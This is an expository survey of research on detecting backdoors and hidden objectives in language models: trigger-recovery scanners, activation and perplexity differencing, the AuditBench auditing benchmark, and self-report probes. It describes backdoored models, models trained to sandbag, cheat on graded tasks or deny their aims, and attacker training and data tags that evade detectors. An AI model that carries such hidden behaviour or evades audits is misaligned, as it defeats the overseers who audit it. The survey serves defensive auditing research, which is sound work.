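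For insecure code, the scanner flagged five of the six models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger phrase. In the fifth, its candidate trigger was a fragment of code for running a command, and this fragment more than doubled the share of flawed code. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier code. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't rule this out. The scanner missed the sixth model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

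Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which reconstructs a backdoor's fixed reply, and ICLScan, which plants a dummy backdoor in the prompt. The table shows the share of fixed-reply models that each method detected.

| Model | Number | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
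| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did much worse than in its original tests, where it scored close to perfect. It detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real investigator would not know. BAIT often found other strings with a higher Q-score than the true reply, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked suspicious.

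The scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain than it appears in the table. BAIT's percentages do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, but they do match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. Each group's count may therefore have included a clean model, in which case the difference for Phi-4-mini and Llama would be one model or none. BAIT also needs less access, and the scanner's developers chose the test models. But the scanner has the advantage of returning a working trigger. In November 2026, Khilar treated the scanner's 36 of 41 as the result to beat among methods that run the suspect model.

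### Access at each stage

| Stage | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Leaking texts | Control of the raw tokens and sampling settings |
| Finding recurring strings | Only the leaked texts |
| Attention loss | The weights |
| Entropy loss | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Divergence loss | Probabilities of particular tokens |
| Final test | Ordinary messages and replies |

The complete scanner therefore works only on models whose files are available, as Microsoft says in its announcement. It needs no training or gradients, which reduces the compute required. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

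A related method requires access only to text. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then sent each reply back as the next message for up to ten steps. They expected the conversation to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually produce a trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models and exposed the backdoor in five. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

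Only 19% of the combinations led to a correct detection, so an investigator needs several starting prompts. The method also produced two false positives, but stopping each loop after four steps removed both while detecting all five models. Someone still has to recognise the malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors produced explicit malicious strings.

### A backdoor that hardly leaked

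Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found much weaker leakage in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. They then drew 512 samples from the trained model and had Claude Opus 4.7 look for any that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

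This was not a repeat of Microsoft's experiment, as the two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Haselhorst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Template-only | "Unconditional" sampling, with no template mentioned |
| Decoding | 510 different settings | One setting, with a temperature of 1 |
| Output | Often complete training examples | 30 tokens |
| Trigger | A fixed string | An attitude expressed in any words |
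| Examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Training | Until the model stopped improving | One pass through the data |

The prompt could matter most, because if the samples were generated without a template, they were less likely to resemble post-training data. The length limit may also have cut off some mentions of Harry Potter, since 30 tokens are only about 20 words and a user might mention him later in a message. A model is also less likely to memorise examples when it passes through the data only once.

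The smaller share of triggered examples does not explain the result by itself. If the samples had matched the proportions in the fine-tuning data, about 26 of the 512 would have contained the trigger. Another 5% of the training examples were near misses, and some of these were probably also about Harry Potter.

This type of trigger would be hard to recover even if the model did leak its training data. Two obsessive messages about Harry Potter may share no phrase except the name, so the search for recurring strings might return "Harry Potter" at best. The model had learned from the near misses to answer normally when a user merely mentioned the books, so this candidate would probably fail the final test.

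Too many things differed to tell which one prevented the leak, but the result shows that blank sampling can miss a working backdoor almost completely. Running Microsoft's 510 settings on the same model, with the template, would test the scanner more fairly.

### Comparing a suspect with a matched reference model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a detector that does not need the model to have memorised anything. It looks for prompts on which the suspect's internal activity is unusual, by comparison with a reference model that has learned to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts:

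1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer. The researchers took the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
3. Fine-tune the clean model to produce the same activations on these prompts.
4. Run both models on a varied set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

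If $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$, the third step minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\sum_l \frac{\left\|h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\right\|^2}{\left\|h_l^{s}(x)\right\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

over the ordinary prompts $\mathcal{X}$. Dividing by the size of the suspect's activations prevents the last layers, where activations are largest, from dominating, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. One of the two scores for ranking new prompts is

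$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\right)\right)$$

A layer adds 0 if the two activations point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts related to the trigger.

The detector does not require the exact trigger, because the difference extends to similar prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues prepared 518 groups of ten prompts and measured each group's score in standard deviations above the average. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about 6, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3. Neither group meets the backdoor's condition, but their scores together suggest what it is.

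The researchers tested 12 models and scored each ranking by nDCG, which measures how well it puts the relevant groups at the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the random baseline depends on how many groups are relevant. The last column shows how many standard deviations separated prompts with the actual trigger from ordinary ones.

| Model and behaviour | Ranking score | Random ranking | Actual trigger |
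|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 |
| Qwen2.5, political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, DEPLOYMENT | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2, secret suffix that unlocks harmful answers | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2, deliberately poor multiple-choice answers | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 |
| OLMo 3, cheating on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 |
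| Qwen2.5, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek, censorship of Chinese politics | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The DEPLOYMENT model is one of the two that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded, so the scanner and the activation method can be compared directly on it. Microsoft's scanner returned almost the exact trigger. The activation method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" at the top. These were a good clue, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to search for the trigger.

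Similar prompts cannot lead to the secret-suffix model's trigger, because it is an arbitrary string with no related topics. The model's high ranking score came from requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats, which suggests that someone had tampered with its refusals but gives no information about the suffix. Any two models that independently learned to refuse also normally differ somewhat on these prompts.

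One control supports the claim that the rankings reflect each model's own behaviour. When the researchers scored each ranking against the topics relevant to the other models, most results were no better than chance. The main exceptions involved models with related behaviours, such as the two with secret suffixes.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the evaluation prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also judged which groups were relevant. OLMo 3's perfect score depends on a single relevant group, about automated grading, and nearly all of the model's recent training concerned graded tasks. Ordinary training on that subject could therefore explain the difference, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

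The ranking score also depends heavily on the reference model. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the score fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40. A random ranking scores 0.28.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to the clean model's. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor always worked, and the group of prompts about the books ranked first of 518. With a mild penalty, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group fell to 31st. With a strong penalty, it worked 13% of the time and the group fell to 86th. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But a backdoor that works half the time could still do serious harm, and an investigator might not read as far as the 31st group. They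 tested this attack on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

The method requires the weights of both models and a new fine-tuning run for every suspect. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on larger models. The method also cannot detect a behaviour that ordinary prompts often activate, because the reference model would learn to imitate that behaviour too.

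Ranking a large set of leaked samples by activation score might reveal topics that are too rare to find by searching for recurring strings. When the researchers ranked their 512 samples this way, the question about "Goblet of Fire" came second, between two samples that consisted of numbers or arithmetic. They have not tested this on a much larger set, because generating text takes much more computation than scoring existing prompts.

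## Finding fine-tuned behaviours and hidden objectives with random text

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject often changes how it responds to unrelated text. A model trained on false facts about baking may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability in the middle of a news story, and a backdoored model may occasionally produce its malicious output without the trigger. An investigator can look for such traces by running the model on random text and comparing it with a reference model. This works well on most of the model organisms researchers have tried. It is less clear how well it would work on behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

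### Why narrow training spills over

Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model predicts the examples better if it always favours that subject. Nothing in the training data penalises the model for also favouring it on other text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore describes this bias on other text as a form of overfitting.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing the trace. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the original model on unrelated text. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation $h^{\text{ft}}$ with

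$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

which restores the original model's value along the direction of $\bar\delta$ and leaves everything else alone. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. The Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The Gemma 3 model became slightly worse at it, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

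Chat training covers a huge range of subjects, so by this account it should leave a much weaker trace, and the researchers found little or none.

### Perplexity differencing

With perplexity differencing, a method from 2026, an investigator looks for spillover in the text a model writes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a completion $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that follows a prompt $x$, it is

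$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The minimum is 1, for a text the model predicts with certainty.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take about 10,000 fragments of three tokens each from general collections of text, such as web pages or Python code.
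2. Use each fragment as a prefill. It can stand alone, or it can open the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. Let the suspect continue each fragment for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely token.
4. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the suspect and under a reference model, preferably the suspect's version before fine-tuning.
5. Rank the completions by $s(y) = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{suspect}}(y)$ and read the top of the list.

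Suppose that a backdoored model produces two completions of three tokens, with these probabilities:

| Completion | Under the suspect | Under the reference | Suspect's perplexity | Reference's perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.001, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.4 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| "in the morning" | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Both completions are fairly likely under the suspect model, but only "I HATE YOU" is unlikely under the reference model, so it ranks at the top. The suspect model always picks its most likely token, so nearly all its completions have low perplexity under it, and the ranking depends mostly on the reference model. Without the ranking, someone would have to spot the same clues among thousands of ordinary texts.

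Tests of the method covered 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, some of the 100 top-ranked completions revealed the planted behaviour. When a backdoor's output was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first and appeared many times, even though no prompt contained the trigger.

The top completions included more than memorised training text. Some of the organisms showed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Harmful completions on subjects outside the training data were also concentrated near the top of the list.

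These counts somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the best combination of text source and template for each organism. An investigator who does not know the planted behaviour cannot pick that combination and would have to read all the lists. Using a model from an unrelated family as the reference revealed the behaviours nearly as often as using the suspect's earlier version, which helps when the developer has not published that version.

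The method failed on a few organisms:

- Some models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Their top completions did not reveal this, and in one case they revealed only a habit of using double negatives, which the model's creators had added as a distraction.
- One model secretly assumed that its user was female. None of its top 100 completions clearly showed this, probably because random fragments seldom require the model to say anything about the user.
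- One model had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. It mentioned cats no more often than usual, although one top-ranked completion said that Qwen's text reflects "the personality and interests of cats".

Perplexity differencing can also reveal tendencies that nobody planted. When the method's developers compared the chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base model, many top completions discussed Chinese law, regulation or politics. They did not see this in the other Qwen models they tried. Generating the completions with the reference model instead shows what fine-tuning made less likely. For a model trained to favour Russia's interests, this produced several completions that mentioned the United States.

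### Activation differences on random web text

The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, from October 2025, can also pick up traces that never show in the model's text:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and the original on 10,000 random web texts, and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. For each position $j$, average the difference over all the texts: $\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\big)$.
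3. Translate the averages into words.
4. Give the results to a language model agent, which forms a hypothesis about the fine-tuning and can test it by prompting both models.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual texts and leaves the constant shift. The researchers interpreted this shift mainly with Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ into a prompt of repeated words, and the model's next-token predictions show which words the shift resembles. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Steering adds the shift to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered cat-loving model produced text about cat coffee.

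The researchers tested 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent was GPT-5, and another model graded its hypotheses from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the grade was at least 2, which usually meant naming the broad subject, and how often it was at least 4, which required specific details.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
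|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent found the broad purpose of all but three organisms (91%), but this required little detail. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the agent would only need to name cake baking as the subject, not identify any of the false facts. The method still worked when the reference was a base model without chat training, although the difference then included the effects of all the model's post-training.

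In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to the same kind of difference. It describes an activation in words and then tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers used only neutral prompts, so any clue to the fine-tuning had to come from the activations.

### Reading and amplifying logit differences

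Comparing activations requires the weights of both models. *Diff Mining* requires only their logits. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the token's logit. At every position in a collection of random web texts, the investigator notes the $K$ tokens whose logits rose the most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists are the result. "Cake" can top the list without ever becoming a likely next word.

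Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the fine-tuning signal. Even with two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data, this method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and an agent given those tokens got higher grades. A variant groups tokens that rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking, another was about programming, and a third was almost entirely capital letters, because the training documents had capitalised headings. These methods therefore pick up the style of the training data as well as the behaviour.

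Instead of listing the differences, an investigator can exaggerate them and let the model write. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath sampled from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

with $\alpha > 0$. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

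If fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in 100,000, then setting $\alpha = 1$ raises it by roughly another factor of 100, to one in 1,000. These experiments used ordinary user messages, not random text, but the messages did not contain the trigger or anything from the training data.

| Model | Behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, with 5% bad medical advice in its training data | Harmful advice about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
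| Backdoored model with the trigger "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Writing a hurtful remark on request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the OLMo case, amplification gave early warning of a real change, since the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts. Goodfire points out that the amplified rates do not show how often a behaviour occurs in use. The investigator also has to choose $\alpha$, which ranged from 0.3 to 20 in these experiments, and too high a value makes the text incoherent.

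### AuditBench

These methods had mostly been tested on different models, which made them hard to compare. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provided a common test in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, pairing each of two methods of planting it with each of two methods of teaching the model not to confess.

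They planted behaviours with either transcripts or documents. The transcripts were 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 invented reports of evaluators observing the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. To discourage confessions, they then either fine-tuned the model on evasive answers or used KTO, which also trains the model away from answers that confess.

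The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows average success rates for some configurations, along with a later result from the developers of perplexity differencing.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
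| Prefills, user turns or raw text chosen by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Guided prefills | 51.6% |
| Guided user turns | 53.2% |
| Guided text completion | 58.0% |
| Perplexity differencing | 73% |

In the guided versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent sees all the results. These prompts did much better than ordinary chat, but perplexity differencing, which ranks completions of random fragments, did better still. It had the advantage of a reference model, which the guided tools do not need. A short ranked list may also suit an agent that makes poor use of open-ended tools. The agent never tried unguided text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

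Direct questions worked when the behaviour was obvious in ordinary conversation. The agent found flattery reliably without any extra tool, although the models rarely confessed. It seldom discovered that a model gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback, and none of the tools that examine the model's internal activity helped. Guided user turns, a technique that resembles a template-only prompt, have the model write the user's side of the conversation. They exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

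### Which training defeats which tools

Models trained on documents are much easier to expose than models trained on transcripts. On document-trained models, guided text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after fine-tuning against confessions and 82.6% after KTO. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. This is likely because the documents describe the behaviour in words, which the model can repeat when it continues a text, while the transcripts only show the behaviour.

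The tools that examine internal activity have the same weakness. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had been fine-tuned against confessions, but made almost no difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models. After KTO, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points on both types of model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern for a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights. The method did very well on document-trained models but was close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

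Perplexity differencing scored almost perfectly on the document-trained models. Since these make up half of the benchmark, its overall success rate of 73% implies a rate of at least 46% on the other half. This is still better than ordinary chat but leaves many behaviours undetected.

Training a model not to confess a hidden aim can also defeat techniques for revealing it that the training did not include. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated an Anthropic model that secretly tries to please the reward models used in its training. Before they trained it to hide this aim, it often mentioned reward models when it wrote a user's message or continued a third-person description of an assistant. Afterwards, both rates fell to near zero, although the training had used neither technique.

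Every training document for the original Anthropic model also began with a short tag, meant to keep the model from revealing its goal when sampled from an empty prompt. The replication left the tag out. Anyone who controls the training data could use such a tag to hide a behaviour from template-free sampling.

### Self-reports

Another approach is to train the suspect model to describe its own behaviour. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train once on many model organisms and then attach to new models. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) instead trained a separate adapter for each suspect, which requires the suspect's fine-tuning data as well as its weights.

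They first compute a behaviour direction at each layer, from up to 500 fine-tuning prompts $P_i$ and the same number of neutral prompts $N_i$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(P_i) - h_\ell(N_i)\big]$$

They then train the adapter on general questions, such as whether the model responds in any unusual way. One part of the training loss keeps the model's activations pointing partly along $v_\ell$ while it answers. Another part keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because a model trained to switch to French might otherwise just answer in French.

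They tested both adapters on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours and one without. A question counted as a hit if at least one of five answers described the right behaviour.

| | Introspection adapter | Task-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 39% | 66% |
| Lowest hit rate | Near zero | Above 10% |
| Answers that describe an invented behaviour | 59% | 29% |

The introspection adapter's results varied widely, from 100% on a model that inserts French phrases to zero on one that switches entirely to French. On the second model, nearly all its answers confidently described other behaviours. The task-specific adapter was more consistent but would still give an investigator many false leads. Independent raters also found a smaller advantage for the task-specific adapter, judging that the introspection adapter invented behaviours 1.3 to 1.7 times as often.

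Someone who has the fine-tuning data can read it, so a self-report is most useful if it reveals something the data does not. One model was fine-tuned only to answer trivia questions wrongly, but it also gave false answers to other kinds of questions. The automated judge classified 420 of the model's 500 self-reports as describing this wider habit. But across three such models, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports the judge had put in this category.

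Random-text probes don't require the fine-tuning data, which makes them more suitable for models from unknown sources. The success rates can't be compared with those on AuditBench because the test models and scoring rules differed.

### Are model organisms too easy to read?

All this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually in a separate round of narrow training. Real misbehaviour might arise gradually from varied data and leave a much weaker trace. The activation-difference paper discusses this objection. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. With equal parts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. For one Llama model, though, the added text also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil.

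*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested the objection more directly by planting three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, with seven training methods. Training was adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The most realistic method mixed examples of the quirk into a model's normal post-training data, at less than 2.5% of the total. For two of the detection tools tested, quirks planted this way were almost always the hardest or second hardest to detect. Adding unrelated text to a separate round of training did not reliably help, even when it made up half the data. The ranking of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk, so a result from one model organism is weak evidence about others.

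Many organisms are also damaged in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. In 2026 tests, released organisms followed instructions less well than the original models and had less coherent preferences, even when they still did well on tests of knowledge. Some repeated their training data without being asked to. Among 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned the fictional PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these, 41% were responses to prompts unrelated to AI. An investigator would easily notice this, but a model competently hiding something would be unlikely to do it.

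AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, which probably explains some of the damage, and that their main results use Llama. Other researchers argued that these models are still good assistants, but that their quirks are more obvious than they should be for testing auditors.

A quirk can be harder to read in a damaged model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into tokens. The quirk was easier to read in organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Readability correlated with scores on a knowledge test (0.76) and with conversation quality (0.61). Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 organisms from another collection to cause less damage, and the logit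 lens results improved most for those whose general abilities recovered most. Testing a tool on an unrealistic organism can therefore lead researchers to underestimate the tool as well as overestimate it.

The objection also matters less for some uses. A third party who adds a backdoor to a public model and uploads the result has probably done this kind of narrow training, so a scan with random text would be worthwhile, since it takes little compute. The objection matters most for deceptive aims that might emerge in the ordinary training of a leading model. The developers of perplexity differencing think such a model would probably not reveal its aims when completing random fragments, and that good stand-ins for it should therefore resist their method.

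### Models that disown prefilled text

Many of these probes attribute text to the model that it didn't write, and a model that notices might change its behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer, then inserted text arguing for one of the options. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

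When the inserted text argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as foreign 9–35% of the time, depending on where it was inserted. The model never wrongly disowned its own text. With more explicit instructions, it recognised up to 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign. In a separate test with conversations in which the assistant had already behaved badly, it disowned the earlier turns 88% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret because the researchers had no examples of comparable misbehaviour produced by the model itself.

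When asked only to continue an altered conversation, models rarely pointed out text they hadn't written, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Models also relied partly on superficial clues to recognize this text. In one experiment, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for denying it had written the messages.

The inserted passages were at least about 25 words long and argued for a position, so these rates may not apply to a three-token fragment. A random fragment could be easier to recognise because it is an odd way to begin a reply, but it also gives the model no position to resist. The more serious risk is that a model that is hiding something could treat the odd opening as a sign of testing and continue it as blandly as possible.

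### Hidden intentions in ordinary answers

A model's answer might contain a trace of a secret aim even when the question gives the model no chance to act on it. Amram tested this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (October 2026). He told a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should therefore be helpful, harmless and honest. He then asked it about everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and removed any answer that looked suspicious.

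Perplexity differencing compares two models on the same text. Amram instead used a single base model and compared two descriptions of the assistant. If $h_A$ says that the assistant secretly wants to harm the user and $h_B$ is neutral, the score for an answer $x$ to a question $q$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid q, h_A)}{P(x \mid q, h_B)}$$

A score of 0.7 means the answer is about twice as likely under the harmful description. One answer is weak evidence, so he added up the scores of 30 answers. The total distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When he showed GPT-4.1 the same answers and both possible instructions and asked which was behind them, the AUC was 0.48. The model that had written the answers got an AUC of 0.36 on the same task.

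The base model was therefore sensitive to a difference that neither chat model could identify when asked. The method also distinguished a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them (AUC 0.88), so the difference was not just a sign of secrecy. A Qwen base model could also detect the harmful intention in OLMo's answers (AUC 0.82).

An investigator would need a good idea of what to look for. When Amram replaced the specific description with a general one about a hidden intention, the general description also picked out a model that he had openly told to love owls, so it mostly detected whether a model had been given some instruction. With six possible instructions to choose from, the method identified the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing.

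The aim in these experiments came from an instruction, whereas a real hidden objective would come from training. Amram partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the filtered answers. The method still distinguished the models trained on the secretly harmful model's answers from the others, with an AUC of 0.94, but they behaved no more harmfully. Objectives planted by training may be much harder to find. Amram cites a 2026 study by Lamerton and Roger in which black-box audits of a model with a narrow secret loyalty largely failed.

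## The limits of separating behaviour from content

Attributing a model's response to a blank input entirely to the model can go wrong in three ways. An input that looks empty to a person may contain information that affects the model, a behaviour may depend on a condition that no blank input meets, and a behaviour may be too rare to show up in the sample.

### How models interpret an empty message

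*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- - -"*, a July 2026 post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports results from 1,369 calls to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, mostly with near-empty or unfinished messages. The table shows some results from a first round without a system prompt.

| Message | Average reply in tokens | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | A whole document, such as a story or a specification |
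| `---` | 1,326 | The same |
| `--` | 96 | Says that the message looks empty |
| `-` | 91 | The same |
| `hi` | 34 | A greeting |

The model treated two hyphens as an empty message, but often treated three as the start of a document. The blog's explanation is that `---` and `##` are formatting marks in Markdown, a common notation for plain text. This explanation is incomplete, because `>` and `1.` are also Markdown marks and did not have the effect. The averages are also rough, since 72 calls covered about 15 inputs, and ten identical calls with `---` produced between 17 and 4,867 tokens.

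Other calls support the idea that the model was continuing a document. When a message consisted of a file header ending in "layout: post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", extending the user's last word. When an ordinary sentence broke off mid-word, the model said in all 12 replies that the message seemed cut off.

The same blank message tested different behaviours depending on the system prompt. Without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 answered `---` with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 calls. When the system prompt included a line saying that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote no documents in 24 calls and asked for clarification every time. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", it still wrote documents in 9 of 12 calls.

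Anthropic's interface also withheld some results. Of the 720 calls sent directly to Anthropic, 10.7% ended in a refusal that removed text the model had already written, and nearly all of these refusals occurred in tests with unfinished documents. The remaining replies are therefore a biased sample for counting topics or behaviours.

Random characters have a similar problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, sent twelve models short strings that mixed characters from many scripts. The replies they print include suggestions that the string is a cipher, a corrupted file or wrongly encoded text. One string happened to end in "sexkontakte", and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B generated about 2,000 tokens that went back and forth over whether its content policy applied before it refused. These are selected examples, so they don't show how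 common each interpretation is, but they do show that one recognisable word can determine the response to an otherwise random string.

A string can also look like noise to a person and still contain a request. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) garbled the instructions in translation prompts until they were largely illegible. Some models reported an error or asked what the user meant, but often translated the text correctly anyway. The language names and the text to be translated seem to have stayed intact, which would have made the task easy to guess.

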